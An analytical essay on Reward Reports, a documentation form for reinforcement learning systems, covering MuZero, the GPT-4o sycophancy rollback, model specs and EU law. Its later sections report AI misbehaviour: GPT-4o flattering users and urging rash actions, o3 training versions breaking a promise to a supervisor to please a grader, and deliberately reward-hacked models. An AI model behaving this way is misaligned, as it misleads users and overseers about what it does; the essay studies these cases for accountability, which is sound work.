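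The report on MuZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, was written with less cooperation. Of the form's 26 entries, six are blank, "N/A" or "Not documented", and the one on data flow says in effect that it isn't well documented. "N/A" is reasonable for recourse, since nobody needs to appeal against a move in Go. "Not documented" under engineering tricks means that the writers couldn't find out. A blank under evaluation validity could mean either. The form would be more informative if writers had to choose among "does not apply", "unknown" and "withheld".

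The changelog is also "N/A", which is odd because the report covers three successive systems: AlphaGo, then AlphaZero, which learned without human games, and then MuZero, which learned without being given the rules. The report does usefully describe a failure. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after Lee played a kind of move that its search had discarded as irrelevant, and AlphaGo followed with a series of bad moves. One oversight metric is whether human opponents improve. Fan Hui, an early opponent, credited AlphaGo with his rise from about 600th to 300th in the world in three months.

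Gilbert and colleagues expected no updates as long as MuZero was playing closed-world games. They consulted their web sources in January 2022. A month later, DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) announced that the company was using MuZero with YouTube to compress video. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, by Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022), the objective is the best picture quality within a limit on data, rather than the win rate given in the sample report. Their version made files 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality. According to Fortune (2022), the system was already handling most YouTube videos, and the US Air Force had used an open-source version to control the radar on a spy plane. By the following year, Google DeepMind (2023) had given MuZero a larger role in YouTube's encoding.

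An August 2022 CHAI post by the form's inventors names the YouTube work as a notable real-world use of reinforcement learning, but the 2023 version of their paper still has the old MuZero report. That report is due for an update when DeepMind releases a new game-playing system, so the video compressor did not trigger one. A Reward Report covers a particular deployment, so YouTube would need its own. Only Google could write that report properly, and the form doesn't require it to.

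### Would regular measurements have helped?

Mehta and colleagues complain that Reward Reports do not track performance on key metrics over time. None of the four sample logs has a series of measurements. The Project Flow log records a "significant decline" without a number, and the BlenderBot 3 report has one set of figures from shortly after launch. Mehta and colleagues would like continuous snapshots of performance, each as detailed as a good model card.

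The comparison with environmental impact statements also applies to the traffic example. The agencies' duty to answer every comment became harder to meet over the years. In 1977, the comments and replies for an oil storage project in Texas filled fifteen pages, but agencies rarely had the staff to answer the larger numbers of comments that came later. Project Flow's imaginary managers have no such duty. The cities may invite public comment, but Caltrans decides whether any of it goes into the next report. A duty to reply might have forced the managers to explain the trucks earlier, although residents would still have had to notice the trucks first.

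Mehta and colleagues also complain that officials assessed environmental effects piecemeal, often without suitable training. As a remedy, they propose sorting users' complaints by the measures of a benchmark such as HELM, which they compare to how the US Environmental Protection Agency handles polluted sites. Inspectors reduce very different kinds of contamination to a single hazard score, and a site above a threshold becomes eligible for long-term federal cleanup. Such a threshold would be a real improvement on whatever definition of "significant" Caltrans might choose.

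BlenderBot 3 is a reason to doubt the rest of the remedy. Its users flagged few of the bad messages and were often wrong about the messages they did flag, so their complaints were a poor sample of what went wrong. Sorting those complaints more carefully would not have revealed the problems that nobody reported.

Standard tests also failed to show an important change. When Xu and colleagues retrained the chatbot's safety classifier on real conversations, its score for detecting unsafe messages in those conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. On three of four standard datasets, the old and new classifiers scored within half a point of each other, and on the fourth the new one did worse. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the old classifier had been filtering the chatbot's messages, so the unsafe ones left in the data were those it had missed. Even so, a log of only the standard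 scores would have shown almost no progress.

Paying people to judge a random sample of real conversations at every review would have avoided both problems. This costs more than counting complaints and still covers only people who use the system. The equivalent for the freeway exit would be regular traffic counts on residential streets, including those in cities that never agreed to the project.

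## Use of the form since 2022, and what developers and laws now disclose

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues intended Reward Reports for audiences outside the company: trade regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission; agencies that set standards or oversee one field, such as the Department of Transportation; and civil society groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Their long-term goal is a certification system in which the designer of an algorithm for a safety-critical field would answer to public authorities much as a civil engineer does. Reward Reports would be part of the paperwork for certification.

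### The intended legal uses

The white paper matches each kind of feedback to a risk and a branch of American law.

| Feedback | Risk | Branch of law | What a report would contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Regulatory capture | Antitrust | Other designs the company could have chosen |
| Behavior | Reward hacking | Liability | Evidence of which harms the company could foresee |
| Exogenous | Goodhart's law | Administrative law | A record of the public functions a system has taken over |

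The antitrust example is a self-driving car company that wants to optimize traffic across a city. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh a restraint on competition against its benefits. If the company had documented its alternatives, a regulator could ask whether a less restrictive design would have worked as well. Once the fleet covered a large enough area, the regulator might also treat it as a common carrier, which must offer everyone fair access. All this depends on the company recording the designs it rejected, and the form covers those poorly.

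Under strict liability, the producer pays for harm whether or not the designers could have foreseen it. A negligence claim has to show that the designers acted irresponsibly given what they could have known, which is hard when the system's behavior emerged in training. Gilbert and colleagues describe Reward Reports as "design receipts" that would help show this. Suppose a vehicle fleet learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood. The designers may be at fault if their reports never mentioned the behavior. The city's planners may be at fault if they read a warning and approved the fleet anyway, and the fleet's managers may be at fault if they hid the warning.

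Gilbert and colleagues expect that greater transparency could shift liability onto the producer. That would help claimants, but it gives a company a reason not to fill in the form. A company lawyer would probably advise against completing a voluntary document that lists foreseeable harms.

Administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions. If a city hands its traffic lights to a vendor's learning system, the officials may not understand the technical choices, and the vendor may lack the officials' judgment about when to use the system. A Reward Report would record who took over which responsibilities and on what terms. The white paper also discusses Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz's proposal that courts should sometimes hold such systems to the constitutional limits that bind government. One of their tests is whether the vendor performs a function that traditionally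 belongs only to the state.

### Who has used the form

No developer of a deployed system appears to have published a Reward Report. The main examples are still the inventors' four samples. Companies may keep similar records internally, but those would not serve the audiences described in the white paper.

The project was most active in 2022. Reward Reports' *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* announced an afternoon workshop that June, where participants would try the form on real or imagined systems. The organizers hoped the workshop would produce a "rich set" of examples and a list of refinements, but the 2023 version of the research paper contains only the four samples. On the project's home page, Gilbert and colleagues still describe the February 2022 white paper as recent and advertise for interns. The team page lists Lambert as about to join DeepMind's robotics group for the summer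 of 2021. The project's main GitHub repository has 27 stars (bookmarks by other users) and six forks (copies that others can work on).

Hugging Face's online course on reinforcement learning includes a unit, *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, that presents Reward Reports and invites readers to contribute. Lambert wrote the unit, so it isn't evidence that others have independently taken up the idea. He argues that private companies run some of the most influential systems with little regulation, and that "the burden of documentation falls on the public". The sample reports on BlenderBot 3 and MuZero show how little of a report the public can fill in.

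Researchers outside the group have cited the form, and Casper and colleagues recommended it in 2023, but citing it takes much less work than completing a report. Other forms for documenting AI are neglected too. In *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 studies that propose such forms. They report "severe reluctance" to use them, because gathering the information is tedious and people doubt that the forms work. People have to complete 78% of the forms entirely by hand. Hugging Face displays model cards beside the models that developers share on its site, but Reward Reports don't yet have a place where people expect to find them.

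### A changed objective: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a good test of what a changelog would add. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25 of that year. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

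OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

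A small invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Let the total reward for an answer be

R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

where P is the primary signal, T is the predicted user rating and w is the weight on ratings. A candid answer has P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a flattering one has P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. With w at 0.2 the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.4 the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The balance tips at one third. Now suppose that two separate changes each have the effect of raising w by 0.1. Starting from 0.2, either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead, and both together do not. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments independently before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself.

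Before release, the combined model's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's user trials use measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. The update had just added thumbs ratings to the reward, so the trial partly measured whether training had raised the ratings it was meant to raise. A Reward Report would count these ratings as a performance metric.

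OpenAI's public statements also leave the history of the reward unclear. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it already used thumbs ratings in training and attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. In its second account, three days later, it called the ratings an additional reward signal. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, took this to be the first use of such a reward and considered it risky. Both accounts could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way, and a dated log would show whether it had.

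An entry written before the release might have looked like this. The facts come from OpenAI's account, while the oversight metric, the prediction and the thresholds are invented.

| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Version | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 24, 2025 |
| Change to the objective | Adds users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, alongside changes to memory and fresher data |
| Reason | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
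| Weights | Influence of each reward signal before and after the change |
| Performance metrics | Thumbs ratings, so trials based on them are not an independent check |
| Oversight metric | Share of test conversations in which the model endorses a user's false claim or rash plan |
| Prediction | Fewer thumbs-down ratings, with no rise in the oversight metric |
| Update trigger | The oversight metric rises by two percentage points, or two expert testers report an unexplained change in behavior |

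The text of a Reward Report alone probably would not have prevented the fault. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, its staff knew of the risk, and some testers had noticed something wrong. The report's update trigger might have prevented it if the company had run the sycophancy test and agreed in advance not to release a model that failed. But an update trigger only requires the makers to revise the document, so the power to stop a release has to come from elsewhere. After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good.

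The log would have helped more with diagnosis, and it would have helped outsiders more than OpenAI, which needed only a few days to diagnose the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They learned of the new reward signal on May 2, after OpenAI had withdrawn the model it helped shape. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes contained too little information.

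One of OpenAI's lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. This lesson fits the entry on exogenous feedback. Flattery does little damage when someone shares a poem, but it is dangerous when they are deciding whether to stop a medical treatment. With a scheduled review of how people used the system, OpenAI might have noticed the shift before changing the reward.

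### Intended behavior is now better documented than reward

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. It covers which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, what the model must never do, and how it should behave by default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it leaves out the exact training recipe because the recipe may change while the desired behavior stays the same.

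The GPT-4o update was the reverse case. The training recipe changed and the model's actual behavior got worse, while the desired behavior stayed the same. Someone who read only the Spec could tell that the flattery was a fault, but not what caused it.

The Spec does contain some commitments about objectives. OpenAI states that it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. In a Reward Report, this statement would belong under optimization intent. To check it, an outsider would also need the part of the report that covers what the company measures and rewards.

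The Spec is also the closest thing to a living document that a large developer publishes. OpenAI keeps the Spec's source in a public repository and planned to post new versions there regularly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include dated summaries of changes to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The company usually aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so a change in the text does not show that a model has changed.

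The same release notes mostly describe the effects of changes to the models. An update in March 2026 reduced teaser-style phrases at the end of answers, and one in May made answers easier to read. None of the entries for January to August 2026 identifies a reward signal. According to an entry from early March, an update "directly reflects user feedback", but it is unclear whether the feedback went into the reward or engineers only used it to decide what to fix.

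Two entries come closer to what Gilbert and colleagues wanted. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the dates on which it had shortened the time one model spends thinking, explained that users preferred faster answers, and admitted that it had cut one setting by mistake. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, which served as an oversight metric with an update trigger.

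Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also mainly describes the character and conduct the company wants. System cards contain more about what happened in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader (whatever scores the model's output) in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This finding is valuable evidence about the effect of a reward, but it does not specify what the reward was.

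| Document | Intended behavior | Reward actually used | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Report | Yes | Yes, if the developer completes it | Yes, with reasons |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, in detail | A few commitments | Yes |
| OpenAI's release notes | Briefly | Rarely | Yes, mostly of effects |
| System cards | Partly | Some evidence from training | Usually a new card for a major model |

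### Why a gap between intention and reward matters

If a developer wants its model to be honest and the grader rewards honesty, a model that cares about what the developer wants will behave the same as one that only tries to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking and devised a way to measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

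They take two copies of a model and train each on synthetic articles, textbooks and papers. For the first copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards one behavior and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the second copy the roles are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader wants f) − rate(grader wants the opposite)

where f is the behavior in question and each rate is how often that copy does f. In both cases the developer wants whatever the grader does not. The second copy is needed because documents that keep mentioning a behavior may make a model do it more often, whoever is supposed to want it.

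*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

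The trend also appeared in coding style, which raises no moral questions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their response to other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that others had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its mean gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The shift was far smaller in a second reward-hacking model, which matched its makers' impression that it had not learned the behavior as deeply.

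These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises in the early version, probably because they made honesty more salient. The gap between the rates and the growth of that gap are therefore more informative than the size of each rate.

A description of intended behavior predicts what a reward-seeking model will do only where the grader rewards that behavior. An auditor who also had an honest account of the reward could test the model where the description and the reward differ. Those tests would still be incomplete, because the model acts on its own estimate of what the grader rewards, which may be wrong. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing versions of a model during training as well as after release. A Reward Report has no entry for such tests, though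 their results would fit under oversight metrics.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of some AI systems to document what those systems optimize, which is the central question of a Reward Report. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Annex IV requires a description of what the system is "designed to optimise for". The documentation must also cover the main design choices and their rationale, the suitability of the performance metrics, changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it after release. Annex XI uses the same phrase for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

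The duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set a later start for high-risk systems. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from this part unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep these records up to date and give them to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but the public cannot read them. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of information that omits what the model is designed to optimize for. Of the audiences in the white paper, regulators therefore now get something close to a Reward Report, while civil society groups still depend on what companies choose to publish.

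### The case for and against publishing the reward

Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a working combination of reward signals takes many experiments to find and a competitor could copy it. This is a good reason to keep exact weights and code private, but a weaker reason to conceal which signals exist. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI identified the new signal, the suspected interaction and the missing test without disclosing any weights, and outsiders could still understand the likely fault. Regulators and auditors can review the remaining details in confidence.

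The work of writing Reward Reports is a serious objection to them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, many with numerous small adjustments, and few people might read a full report on each. A company could reduce the work by writing an entry only when it adds or removes a reward signal or substantially changes the weights. Engineers need that information anyway when something goes wrong. The small changes that this rule skips could still add up, as they may have done in April 2025, so the entry would have to cover the combined update.

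Publishing a metric can also make it less reliable. People who know exactly what a recommender rewards can produce content to suit it, and an organized group could flood a chatbot with ratings. Users can already see the thumbs buttons, so disclosing that these ratings affect the reward reveals little. A company could reasonably withhold details of how it filters out fake ratings, which are more sensitive.

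In work on reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed models' behavior by training them on documents about what graders reward. Developers train on text from the web, so published Reward Reports could teach later models about their graders. The experiments used large sets of documents written for the purpose, and a few real reports among billions of pages would presumably have much less effect. Developers could also filter the reports out of the training data. The risk is still a reason to share the details of hidden tests with auditors but omit those details from the public version.
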